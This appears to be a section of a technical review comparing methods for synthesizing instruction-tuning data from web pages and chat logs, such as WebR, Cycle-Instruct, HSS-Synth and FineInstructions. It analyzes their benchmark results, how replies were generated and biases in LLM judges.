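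Extraction needs pages that contain questions, while backtranslation needs pages that could pass for answers. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that both requirements rule out too much of the web. Their method, WebR, accepts almost any page and uses it in one of two ways. In both, a model first guesses who wrote the page, in up to 30 words, and then writes a request that suits this person.

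A model invents an editing task for a web page, such as "Turn this into a five-step checklist for guests at my holiday cottage, in under 80 words." The task and the page together form the instruction, and the model then writes the response. Advertisements on the page can stay in, because ignoring them is part of the task.

As in backtranslation, the model writes a request that the page would answer. It then answers the request without the page and revises that answer using the page as a reference. If the request is about descaling a kettle, the first answer might recommend citric acid, and the revision could add the page's advice to use vinegar and wait an hour.

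For half of the pages, the request concerns only one part of the text. Jiang and colleagues made 100,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini, two-thirds of them with the page in the instruction. They chose this 2:1 mix by training Llama3-8B on different proportions:

| Page in the instruction : page as draft | Instruction-following tests | Knowledge, reasoning, maths and code tests |
|---|---|---|
| instruction only | 25.3 | 52.3 |
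| 2:1 | 28.4 | 52.4 |
| 1:1 | 27.9 | 52.0 |
| 1:2 | 27.7 | 51.4 |
| draft only | 27.5 | 49.0 |

Putting every page in the instruction lowers instruction-following scores by about 3 points, and using every page as a draft lowers scores on the other tests by about the same amount. The three mixtures score within about a point of each other, so the results are stronger evidence for mixing the two uses than for the exact ratio.

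Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the revision step, so that in the draft pairs the page inspired the request but did not influence the answer. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to open questions, fell from 34.2 to 31.6. The score on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check constraints such as length, rose from 43.6 to 44.7. These results are mixed, although the paper calls the overall effect a substantial drop. Only a third of the pairs had a revision step, which limits how large the effect of removing it could be.

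Jiang and colleagues estimate that generating all 100,000 pairs costs $38.57 at GPT-4o-mini's bulk prices, or about 0.04 cents per pair. Guessing the authors accounts for $4.88, and the pairs with the page in the instruction cost $16.92. There are half as many pairs with the page as a draft, but they cost nearly the same, $16.77, because each needs an extra call in which the model reads both the page and the first answer.

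WebR's responses are fluent regardless of the page's quality, so its failures are easy to overlook. The revision prompt presents the page as the basis for the improved answer, so a page that recommended cleaning kettles with bleach could make a correct first answer wrong. The editing tasks can also be artificial, because the prompt requires detailed constraints that few real users would type.

### Checking that the instruction fits the text

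Every method except extraction relies on a model to guess what someone might have asked. Li and colleagues checked these guesses by having a model rate each instruction-response pair. Two later methods instead test whether one half of a pair can be recovered from the other.

*CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to avoid needing seed pairs. It sorts paragraphs crudely, treating those with a question mark as questions and all others as answers. A model cleans up both kinds, and two models then train each other.

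1. The forward model writes an answer $\hat{y}$ to each real question $x$.
2. The backward model learns to recover the real question from that answer.
3. The backward model writes a question $\hat{x}$ for each real answer $y$.
4. The forward model learns to recover the real answer from that question.

The losses for steps 2 and 4, averaged over the real questions and the real answers respectively, are

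$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i} \log p_\psi(x_i \mid \hat{y}_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fwd}} = -\frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid \hat{x}_j)$$

Within the loop, generated text serves only as input, and each model learns to reproduce text that came from the page, apart from the tidying. But the finished dataset includes both generated questions and generated answers. An optional filter passes the generated half of each pair through the opposite model and removes the 5% of pairs whose reconstructions are furthest in meaning from the originals.

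Shen and colleagues tried this on 40,000 fragments of articles from the how-to site wikiHow. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on four knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 47.1 to 51.1 after training on the filtered pairs. Models trained with ordinary backtranslation, with seed pairs making up 5 to 20% of the data, scored 48.0 to 49.6. A model trained on a complete set of reference pairs scored 51.0, but GPT-4o mini had written the missing halves of those pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can replace labels from GPT-4o mini, which is a weaker result than replacing labels from people.

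The question-mark rule would mislabel the kettle page. The paragraph of advice contains "Still seeing white flakes?", so the rule would count the whole paragraph as a question and the advertisement as an answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail on narrative and explanatory text.

The loop can also end with a wrong instruction. One response in the data lists animals and how many legs each has. Backtranslation produced a request for a computer program that prints how many legs an animal has. After two rounds, Cycle-Instruct produced a request to sort words into nouns and verbs. The paper presents this as progress because the new request is at least a classification task, but the list of animals doesn't answer it.

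*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks instructions more directly. It is designed for the humanities and social sciences, where questions seldom have a single correct answer. After writing an instruction for a page, a model answers it without seeing the page, and a judge model compares this answer with the page. If the main points differ, the instruction has probably left out something important, and HSS-Synth drops the pair. For a page about descaling a kettle with vinegar, "How do I look after my kettle?" might produce advice about wiping the outside, and would fail. "How do I descale a kettle with vinegar?" would probably pass. For the pairs that pass, the model answers again with the page in view, and this second answer becomes the training response.

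Peng and colleagues measured the effect of each step by training Qwen3-8B-Base and averaging its scores over eight abilities. Before this training, the model averaged 50.7. Training on generated instructions without the check raised the average to 51.3, adding the check raised it to 55.2, and also giving the model the page as it answered raised it to 57.8. More than half of the gain from the check came from tests with long texts, where the score rose from 28.4 to 47.2. The score for following instructions stayed at 38.7 with the check and rose to 47.7 only when the model was given the page as it answered.

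The check would usually reject a short, natural question about something the model doesn't know, even though the model could learn the most from pages that answer such questions. A model can reproduce a page it hasn't seen only if it already knows the content or the instruction reveals it. HSS-Synth relies heavily on the instruction, which has to summarize the page's main points, structure and length.

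### How much human writing is left

When a model rewrites more of a page, the result reads better as a reply but contains less human writing. Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of how this affects training. They used Llama3-70B to apply several methods to the same web documents, then trained Llama3-8B on 100,000 pairs from each method. They also included Magpie, which has the model write both the requests and the replies without using web pages.

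| Training data | Source of the responses | Average on instruction-following tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 7.3 |
| WebInstruct method | answers found on pages, then refined | 10.0 |
| Backtranslation | page text, unchanged | 13.7 |
| Magpie | the model alone | 24.2 |
| WebR | the model, with the page to work from | 28.2 |

Responses that a model wrote from scratch scored far higher than text taken from pages, and giving the model the page added another 4 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WebInstruct, which was designed for science and mathematics and drew on carefully chosen quiz sites. Three of the four tests also use a GPT-4 model as the judge, which may favour replies that sound like an assistant. That preference can't fully explain the results, because backtranslation and WebR rank in the same order on IFEval, which doesn't use a judge.

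Peng and colleagues measured how much text their answers share with the page. The longest stretch of identical text was about twice as long when the model could see the page. Their copy ratio, which is twice the length of that stretch divided by the length of the answer, was 0.78 with the page and 0.42 without it. These values are hard to reconcile with the average lengths in the same paper, which would give ratios below 0.1. The two kinds of answer had similar overlap in four-token sequences, at 27.4 and 25.1. The model clearly copies more when it can see the page, but most of the wording may still be its own.

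Rewriting also removes some of the variety that makes web text attractive. Nguyen and colleagues used an automatic tagger to count the topics and intentions in each response. Filtered web pages averaged 8.3 tags, their rewritten versions 6.6, and a set of GPT-4 replies 4.4. By this measure, rewriting removes about a fifth of the variety, though some of that is clutter like the water filters.

When a model writes the responses, the dataset is partly distilled from that model, even if every example began as a web page. Mostly the human author's information can survive, such as advice to use vinegar and wait an hour. The instructions are usually synthetic too, and Nguyen and colleagues found that training on them produced a weaker model than training on requests people had typed to ChatGPT, even at similar lengths. Another approach is therefore to start with real users' requests and look for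 web pages that answer them.

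## Which source trains better instruction followers

Researchers usually compare instruction datasets by training the same base model on each one and testing the resulting models. Several papers have compared chat logs and web-based data this way. In most of these comparisons, the datasets also differ in their prompts, number of examples and response generator, so a higher score may have little to do with where the data came from.

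### Comparisons of whole datasets

Jiang and colleagues also compared two sets of chat logs with web-based methods on Llama3-8B. The score is the average of five numbers from four instruction-following tests.

| Training data | Examples | Who wrote the replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 652,000 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 23.0 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | ChatGPT | 20.7 |
| Backtranslation | 100,000 | authors of web pages | 13.7 |
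| WebInstruct method | 100,000 | web pages, refined by Llama3-70B | 10.0 |
| WebR | 100,000 | Llama3-70B | 28.2 |

The paper prints 22.7 for ShareGPT, but the five scores listed beside it average 20.7.

At face value, chat logs beat web text that keeps its original wording, and WebR beats both. But WildChat's replies came mostly from GPT-3.5, and the choice of model that writes the replies can affect scores substantially. In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues trained on Magpie's prompts twice, once with replies from Llama3-70B and once with replies from GPT-4o-mini. The average score rose from 24.2 to 29.9, a gain of 5.7 points, which is larger than WebR's 5-point lead over WildChat.

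They also ran a fairer comparison, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote all the replies and every set had 100,000 pairs. WebR scored 33.7, and a mix of prompts from existing instruction datasets scored 31.3. A set made from half of each scored 35.6. This combined set was no larger than the others, so each source seems to offer something the other lacks.

This still doesn't settle whether logs or web pages are better, because the mix also includes prompts that came from models. Jiang and colleagues drew its prompts from datasets with high, medium and low human effort. The high-effort group includes WildChat and ShareGPT, and the low-effort group consists of the model-generated Alpaca and Evol-Instruct. WebR's lead also depended on the model being trained. In tests on four sizes of Qwen2.5, the mix was half a point ahead on average at 1.5 billion parameters, but WebR was 2.8 points ahead at 14 billion.

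Nguyen and colleagues compared their rewritten web pages with the first exchange of each ShareGPT conversation, at equal dataset sizes. The figures are win rates against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, 12,800 pairs | Llama-2-70B, 51,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 72.7% | 88.6% |
| Web text, filtered | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Web text, filtered and rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

With 805 test questions, each win rate has a sampling error of about ±3 points for the smaller model and ±2 for the larger. The order is the same at both sizes, which is mildly reassuring, but the gap between ShareGPT and filtered web text is too small to be strong evidence that one is better. The replies also came from three different places: ChatGPT, web authors and Llama-2-70B-chat.

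Their test of rewriting against distillation is much cleaner. It isolates the value of the web page, because the only difference was whether the model writing the replies could see it. However, the 2.6-point gap is about as large as chance could produce if the two sets of comparisons were independent, and the result doesn't apply to chat logs.

In 2026, Peng and colleagues found a similar order when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on up to 230,000 pairs per dataset. The model's average score over eight abilities was 55.5 with WebR, 51.7 with WildChat and 37.6 with a version of backtranslation. It scored 50.7 before fine-tuning, so WildChat raised the average by only one point and backtranslation lowered it by 13.1.

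Better replies can easily reverse the ranking. In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on several datasets. They tested it on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chat logs, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Source of the prompts | Response generator | Pairs | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 778,380 | 21.7 |
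| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama-3.1-405B | 453,737 | 30.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Gemma-2-27B | 453,861 | 36.2 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Gemma-3-27B | 250,333 | 48.3 |
| Web pages, using WebR | Llama-3-70B | 87,490 | 26.6 |
| Web pages, using WebR | GPT-4o-mini | 87,498 | 37.2 |

Models trained on WildChat with its original replies score 15 points lower than those trained on the better WebR set, while models trained on LMSYS prompts with replies from Gemma-3 score 11 points higher. The second comparison is no fairer than the first, since Gemma-3 is newer than GPT-4o-mini and wrote nearly three times as many replies. WildChat came last even though the test consists of real users' requests, which should have suited it. The most likely reason is that its replies are old.

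### The same prompts with different replies

Measuring the response generator's effect requires holding the prompts fixed. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) collected new replies to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open-weight models. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six generators. MMLU-Pro, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

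| Response generator | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.0 | 37 | 30 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini, 52B | 25.1 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1 | 38 | 33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.3 | 29 | 30 |
| Command R+, 104B | 13.4 | 28 | 32 |

With the same prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores range from 13.4 to 41.0 depending on the generator. The gaps between logs and web text in Jiang and colleagues' table are all much smaller. The generator's size predicts scores poorly, since the largest model produced the lowest score on AlpacaEval 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama produced the highest on IFEval. The knowledge scores hardly differ.

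Mixing replies from several generators didn't help either. The result was about what averaging the separate models would give, so Feuer and Hegde recommend finding the best generator and using only that one. In a small experiment, models learned better from generators in their own family.

The RE-WILD training mix combines 246,750 WildChat conversations, with replies from Qwen2.5-72B, with 99,800 multiple-choice exam questions and 20,000 algebra problems. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher average score across nine tests when trained on RE-WILD than when trained on Ai2's Tulu 3 mix, even though RE-WILD has about 40% as many examples. The better replies probably explain some of the improvement, but the exam questions may also have helped, because they come from the training material for MMLU and one of the nine tests is a harder version of MMLU.

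Results from LMSYS-Chat-1M are similar. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) took the opening requests from the dataset's non-toxic conversations and kept 453,889 after removing duplicates. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on these requests paired with different replies, and scored it from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations judged by GPT-4.

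| Replies to the LMSYS prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| original, chosen at random where there were several | 4.10 |
| original, best one chosen by Gemma-2-27B | 4.15 |
| new, from Gemma-2-27B | 6.40 |
| new, from Llama-3.1-405B | 6.82 |

Choosing the best logged reply added 0.05 points, while replacing the replies added more than 2. The gain from selection was limited because it could only affect prompts that appeared more than once in the log. Even so, a developer with this log would gain far more from regenerating the replies than from selecting among them.

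### Prompts from people and prompts from models

When a model writes the replies, a conversation log contributes only its prompts. Ma and colleagues compared user prompts from LMSYS with Magpie's model-written prompts. With Llama-3.1-405B writing the replies and 49,052 pairs in each set, training on the users' prompts produced a score of 6.20, compared with 5.61 for Magpie's. With Gemma-2-27B and 200,000 pairs, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

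These comparisons control for dataset size and the response generator, which few others do, but selection may still favour the logs. To match Magpie's sizes, Ma and colleagues kept only the log pairs that a model had rated highest (the top 11% in the smaller test). Magpie's pairs may not have been selected as strictly.

In an experiment with DPO, however, synthetic prompts worked better than human ones. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) has a model reason and plan before it writes each new prompt, then filters the results. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these prompts raised its score on general instruction following from 27.1 to 54.7, while WildChat's prompts raised it to 50.7 at best. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the human prompts.

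Human prompts did better than one kind of generated prompt and worse than another, so it is hard to claim that prompts are better just because people wrote them. Generated prompts compare more favorably with human ones when the model plans before writing and the results are filtered than when the model is given nothing to work from.

Web pages can also improve generated prompts. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) infers what document, user and motive might lie behind a real instruction, then imitates that process to write a million new instructions from web pages. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, this dataset scored 53.4, above WildChat's 51.7 but below Magpie's 54.6. Each dataset used a different response generator.

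The most direct evidence on logs and web pages as sources of prompts comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that requests typed to ChatGPT did better than backtranslated ones. Together with their result on rewriting, this suggests that logs are more useful for the request and web pages for the reply. But both results come from Llama-2 models and one research group, and WebR's lead over the mix of existing prompts shows that the pattern may not hold for other ways of using a page.

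### What LLM judges reward

Many of these results depend on an LLM judge, and the choice of test can change which dataset wins. In Jiang and colleagues' table, the original Magpie data beats WildChat 23.6 to 14.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an LLM judge, but WildChat wins 39.5 to 33.8 on IFEval, which doesn't use one.

Peng and colleagues found that models trained on WebR outscored those trained on WildChat by an average of 3.8 points. More than half of that lead comes from tests of writing that Claude models scored. On the tests of world knowledge and commonsense reasoning, results for the two datasets are within a quarter of a point of each other.

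Length is one thing that judges reward. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a plain win rate and another that corrects for it. Ichinose and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much the correction can matter:

| Training data | Plain win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, using WebR with GPT-4o-mini | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| LMSYS prompts with Gemma-2-27B | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The web-based set scores higher without the correction, but applying it puts the log-based set ahead. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the web-based set stays ahead after the correction, but its lead shrinks from 11 points to less than 1.

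Judges also respond to style, which models copy closely from their training data. Feuer and Hegde counted formatting in replies to 80 MT-Bench questions. Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times, and the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on its replies used it 808 times. Llama-3.3-70B used it 406 times, and the model trained on its replies used it 331 times. Qwen and the model trained on its replies also used far more headings than the other pair.

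The two large models are roughly tied on AlpacaEval, but the student trained on Qwen's replies was much better. In the judge's written explanations, Feuer and Hegde found that words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed" were more common for Qwen's student, and "lacks" and "misleading" for Llama's. When they read the answers themselves, they often agreed with the judge, so its preference wasn't simply for superficial style.

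But a student model can learn its teacher's thorough style without learning the teacher's knowledge. On 5 of the 80 questions, the judge ranked Qwen's student above Llama's student but below Llama-3.3-70B itself. Factual accuracy was a key reason in four of those cases.

A model that gets a high score from a judge can also have serious weaknesses. *Tulu 3*, the paper on Ai2's recipe, compares several models of about 8 billion parameters. The one trained on Magpie has the best AlpacaEval 2 score, 49.0, and the worst average over all twelve tests. It solved 5% of the problems in MATH, compared with 44% for the finished Tulu 3 model. Some of the lowest scores reflect answers in the wrong format, so the real difference in ability may be smaller.

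### What open recipes take from each source

*Tulu 3* (2024) lists its full training mix of 939,344 SFT prompts, of which 100,000 (11%) come from WildChat and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Models generated about 285,000 more, mostly mathematics problems, written as questions that people in various occupations might ask. The rest includes academic tasks, code, safety examples and multilingual data, and nothing comes directly from a general web crawl. WildChat supplies a larger share of the preference learning prompts, almost a quarter. The developers left out ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used in training.

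They also trained Llama-3.1-8B without certain parts of the SFT mix. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics problems.

| Removed from the mix | Average of 12 scores | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 |
| prompts from imagined people | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 |
| mathematics data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 |

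Removing WildChat lowers the average by 1.2 points, more than the 0.3-point spread across five runs with different random seeds. The largest drop is on AlpacaEval 2, which measures open-ended chat. Generated prompts matter much more than WildChat for following exact instructions, and so does mathematics data for mathematics. Nothing replaced the removed examples, so a little of each drop may come from the smaller dataset.

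The same paper includes an 8-billion-parameter version of MAmmoTH2, the model trained on questions and answers extracted from web pages. It scores 30.5% on MATH, close to the Tulu 3 SFT model's 31.5%, but less than half as much as that model on IFEval. This suggests that web data selected for one subject can compete with a much broader mix on that subject without teaching a model to follow instructions in general.

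Tulu 3 used only the part of WildChat with GPT-4 replies and kept those replies unchanged. A year later, *Olmo 3* used more of WildChat's prompts but replaced the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies with new ones from GPT-4.1. This fits the experiments above, in which the prompts stayed useful much longer than the replies.

Another open mix, SmolTalk, relies mainly on conversations that models wrote from start to finish. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared SmolTalk with the Tulu 3 mix using the same base models and settings. They then had Llama-3.3-70B rate every example in both and combined the best into a smaller mix called TuluTalk.

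| Training mix | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B, average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 940,000 | 50.3 |
| SmolTalk | 1,040,000 | 51.4 |
| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 51.6 |

TuluTalk's advantage over SmolTalk is tiny, though it also came out ahead on four other small models. More usefully, it did so with 23% fewer examples. We can learn little about logs from this comparison because the mixes differ in almost everything. For example, about 95% of Tulu 3's examples are single exchanges, while 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations.

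An early version of TuluTalk also shows a risk of filtering by quality alone. In a trial with about 80,000 examples, requests for information made up 12% of the data after the strictest filter, compared with 25% in Tulu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Adding back 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk raised Llama's GSM8K score from 66.6 to 69.5 and its score on a coding test from 48.8 to 51.2. Its IFEval score fell slightly, and its overall average was still below the average from training on 100,000 SmolTalk examples.

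### How much fine-tuning data can teach

Two papers from 2023 shaped much of this work. *LIMA* argued that knowledge comes from pretraining and used about 1,000 examples, most of them carefully chosen answers from the web. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* examined models trained on ChatGPT's outputs. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the gains from distillation soon levelled off, and a model improved at a specific skill only if the data covered that skill.

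Both papers gave developers reasons to prefer good human writing to more imitation, but open recipes later relied heavily on model-written replies. On knowledge, the later evidence mostly supports the 2023 view. Peng and colleagues trained the same base model on 14 existing datasets. It scored 77.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before training and between 75.8 and 77.5 afterward. Feuer and Hegde used six tests to compare student models trained on outputs from Qwen and Llama. The stronger teacher produced the stronger student only half the time, as expected by chance.

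Recent experiments have found more benefit from larger datasets than early ones did. Tulu 3's average score was still rising at the full mix of over 900,000 examples, with large gains in mathematics, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. Feuer and Hegde trained on 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 WildChat conversations. The gains soon tapered off with the original GPT replies but continued with replies from three newer models. The early plateau may therefore have been due as much to the replies available in 2023 as to imitation itself.

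Ichinose and colleagues took the problem of knowledge transfer as their starting point. If a student can't absorb what its teacher learned in pretraining, they reasoned, that knowledge is only noise in the training data. Their method, CoDIT, compares the teacher after its training as an assistant with the same model before it. For each possible next token $v$, it calculates

$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log P_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

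where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ the reply so far. It picks the token with the highest score, ignoring any that the assistant finds too unlikely. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 in both versions, and another has gone from 0.1 to 0.3. The first scores 0 and the second 1.10, so CoDIT picks the second even though the assistant would normally favour the first.

With LMSYS prompts and Gemma-3-27B as the teacher, CoDIT raised Llama-3.1-8B's WildBench score from 48.3 to 54.1. Having a judge pick the best of five ordinary replies raised it only to 49.0. A judge model rated CoDIT's replies about the same as ordinary ones, so the gain doesn't seem to come from better-looking answers. Ichinose and colleagues believe it comes from removing knowledge, but that is less certain because the method changes the wording of the whole reply.

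## Matching users' prompts to web documents

If logs provide better requests and web pages provide better answers, a developer might try to combine the two, but few pages answer the exact question a user typed. Backtranslation and WebR avoid this problem by having a model write a new request for each page. Other methods keep part of a real request and adapt it to the page.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, kept the wording. Instruction tuning normally starts from a model pretrained on ordinary text, but they trained models from scratch on instruction-response pairs alone.

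### From a question to a finished pair

Patel and colleagues gathered over 21 million requests from 20 datasets. They removed harmful requests and any that overlapped with common tests, which left about 18 million. They then used models to turn each request into a template by replacing its specific parts with labelled gaps. Llama-3.3-70B did this for about 50,000 requests, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on those examples did the rest. The small model also described the kind of document that could fill each template's gaps and answer the resulting request.

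An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Patel and colleagues trained one to place web documents close to the descriptions of templates that suit them. A template becomes a candidate for a document if their similarity is above 0.865, a threshold the researchers chose by hand.

A single vector would blur the topics of a long page, so each page gets six: one for the whole text and five for different regions. In a page of $T$ tokens, region $k$ is centred on token $c_k = kT/6$, and the weight of token $t$ in that region's vector is proportional to

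$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t - c_k}{0.05\,T}\right)^2\right)$$

On a 1,200-token page, the centres are at tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. A token 60 places from a centre has 61% of the central token's weight, and a token 200 places away, at the next centre, has 0.4%. The position of the region that matched a template has a correlation of 0.99 with the position of the text the answer comes from.

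A 3-billion-parameter model fills the gaps in a template using the document and writes the answer, at least 80% of which should be copied from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the first and last words of each copied passage, and a program inserts the rest. The model can also reject a template that doesn't fit the document.

**Filtering.** A small judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and Patel and colleagues keep those that score at least 4.

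One of their examples shows the whole process:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | what effects does {a medical or psychological condition} have? |
| Document | a mailing-list post about how often people with diabetes should floss |
| Instruction | what effects does diabetes have? |
| Response | "Diabetes has several effects, including", then a copied passage about gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss |

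The original question might have been about asthma or depression. The finished question is natural, but the answer covers only the mouth because the page does. The answer also keeps the post's misspelling, "xerosomia". Copying keeps invented facts out of the pair, but the answer is then only as complete and well written as the page.

Templates with many gaps can also produce unnatural requests. In another example, someone wants guidelines for a medical note that will help a physician "review the work of the clinical investigation of a medical issue". The original request probably made sense for a technical report, but few people would ask for a medical note this way. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complex templates are hard to match and fill.

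### Whose requests they are

The pipeline greatly changes the mix of requests. The published pool, FineInstructions' *real_queries_raw*, has 22.1 million entries. For the larger of two web corpora, Patel and colleagues report where the templates behind about 1.08 billion generated instructions came from:

| Source | Share of the pool | Share of generated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 46% | at most 1% |
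| Reddit | 34% | about 27% |
| GooAQ | 14% | about 50% |
| WildChat | 3% | about 6% |
| LMSYS chats | 3% | about 9% |

Chatbot logs account for only about 15% of the instructions, and half come from search questions. This is probably because a short, general question fits many pages, while a typical StackExchange question is so specific that it fits almost no page but its own. Only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates were used.

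GooAQ's questions come from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so it isn't a log of individual searches either. *GooAQ* (2021) explains that its creators started with words such as "who" and "where", collected the suggested questions, and typed the beginnings of those questions back in to find more. The questions average about 8 tokens. They probably reflect what many people search for, but the dataset is older than ChatGPT, and people phrase questions differently for a search engine than for a chatbot.

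Matching also favours requests that a web page can answer, so it loses many of the requests that set chatbots apart from search engines. A page may explain what a cover letter should include, but it is unlikely to contain the letter a particular person needs. When Patel and colleagues had a model classify the instructions, only 6.4% asked for a task, such as writing a critique, instead of information. Code made up 0.25% and mathematics 0.58%. By contrast, InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing or brainstorming, and requests for fiction are common in WildChat.

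### Results with equal numbers of tokens

To test the data, Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on two web corpora of 23 billion and 300 billion tokens. Within each corpus, every method used the same source documents and the same number of training tokens. MixEval combines questions from existing tests, and a GPT-5 mini judge grades the answers against a reference. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the one in that row.

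| Corpus | Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101, out of 10 | FineInstructions wins, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23B | original pages | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| 23B | pages with academic-style questions | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| 23B | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | |
| 300B | original pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| 300B | rephrased pages | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
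| 300B | pages with varied questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| 300B | Nemotron-CC, a mixture of rewriting tasks | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| 300B | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | |

The MixEval gains are much larger than the sampling error, which is about ±1.5 points with 4,000 questions. On the larger corpus, about two-thirds of the 9-point gain over the original pages comes from two component tests. The MMLU score rose from 28.0 to 45.2, and the score on DROP, a reading comprehension test, rose from 13.6 to 38.0. The score on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts and makes up a third of MixEval, rose only from 20.4 to 20.9. The FineInstructions model was much better at answering several kinds of question, but these results give little evidence that it remembered more facts.

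The models trained on original pages had no instruction tuning, which a developer would normally add. Patel and colleagues looked through the responses and found that all the models could answer in a reasonable format. Even so, the experiment doesn't compare FineInstructions with the usual pretraining followed by SFT.

*It's All Training* (2026) makes that comparison for SYNTH, a different set of generated questions and answers. Models with 600 million parameters that were trained on web text and then post-trained still scored 11 to 17 points below one trained only on SYNTH. This suggests that training on pairs from the start can do more than teach the format.

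But Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, got the opposite result for SYNTH, which averaged 10.0 on their tests, compared with 13.8 for the best web corpus. They used a different model size and had models complete a text after three worked examples. The choice of test may explain much of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues report that models trained on pairs give long answers and assign low probabilities to short ones, so tests that compare the probabilities of short answers are a poor fit for these models.

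The FineInstructions paper also says its method would likely do worse than ordinary pretraining on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, but it does not report perplexity results. A model that will only answer questions may not need to predict web pages well, but this could be a drawback for a model that developers plan to adapt to other uses.

Mixing pairs with ordinary text might avoid some of it. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite good web pages as lists of frequently asked questions. The average score was 11.8 after training on the original pages, 13.1 after training on the rewritten pages, and 14.5 after training on an equal mix of the two. Patel and colleagues did not try a mixture.

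FineInstructions also helped at other model sizes. MixEval scores rose from 18.5 to 31.9 with 300 million parameters and from 33.0 to 42.6 with 7 billion. At 7 billion, however, its MT-Bench-101 score was 4.3, compared with 4.4 for the original pages. These models are small by current standards, and LLM judges scored all three benchmarks.

### Do the users' own words matter?

No experiment in *FineInstructions* isolates the effect of user-written templates by running the same pipeline with templates invented by a model. The closest competitor on MixEval, the pages with varied questions and answers, differs in several ways. Its questions may make sense only alongside the page, such as "What club does Helen like?", and it doesn't use the copied answers or the same judge filter.

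Patel and colleagues removed only that filter, and the results were mixed. On the larger corpus, the filtered version won 61.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the unfiltered one, but their MixEval scores were almost the same. On the smaller corpus, filtering raised the MixEval score from 30.1 to 31.7, but the filtered version won only 46.5% of the AlpacaEval comparisons.

*Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) ran a cleaner test on search models. It used the same 10,000 web documents with either people's Bing queries or model-written ones, and kept the rest of the training the same. Training on the model-written queries gave a slightly higher score on BEIR, a collection of search tests (42.9 versus 42.2). A search model only has to match queries to documents, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

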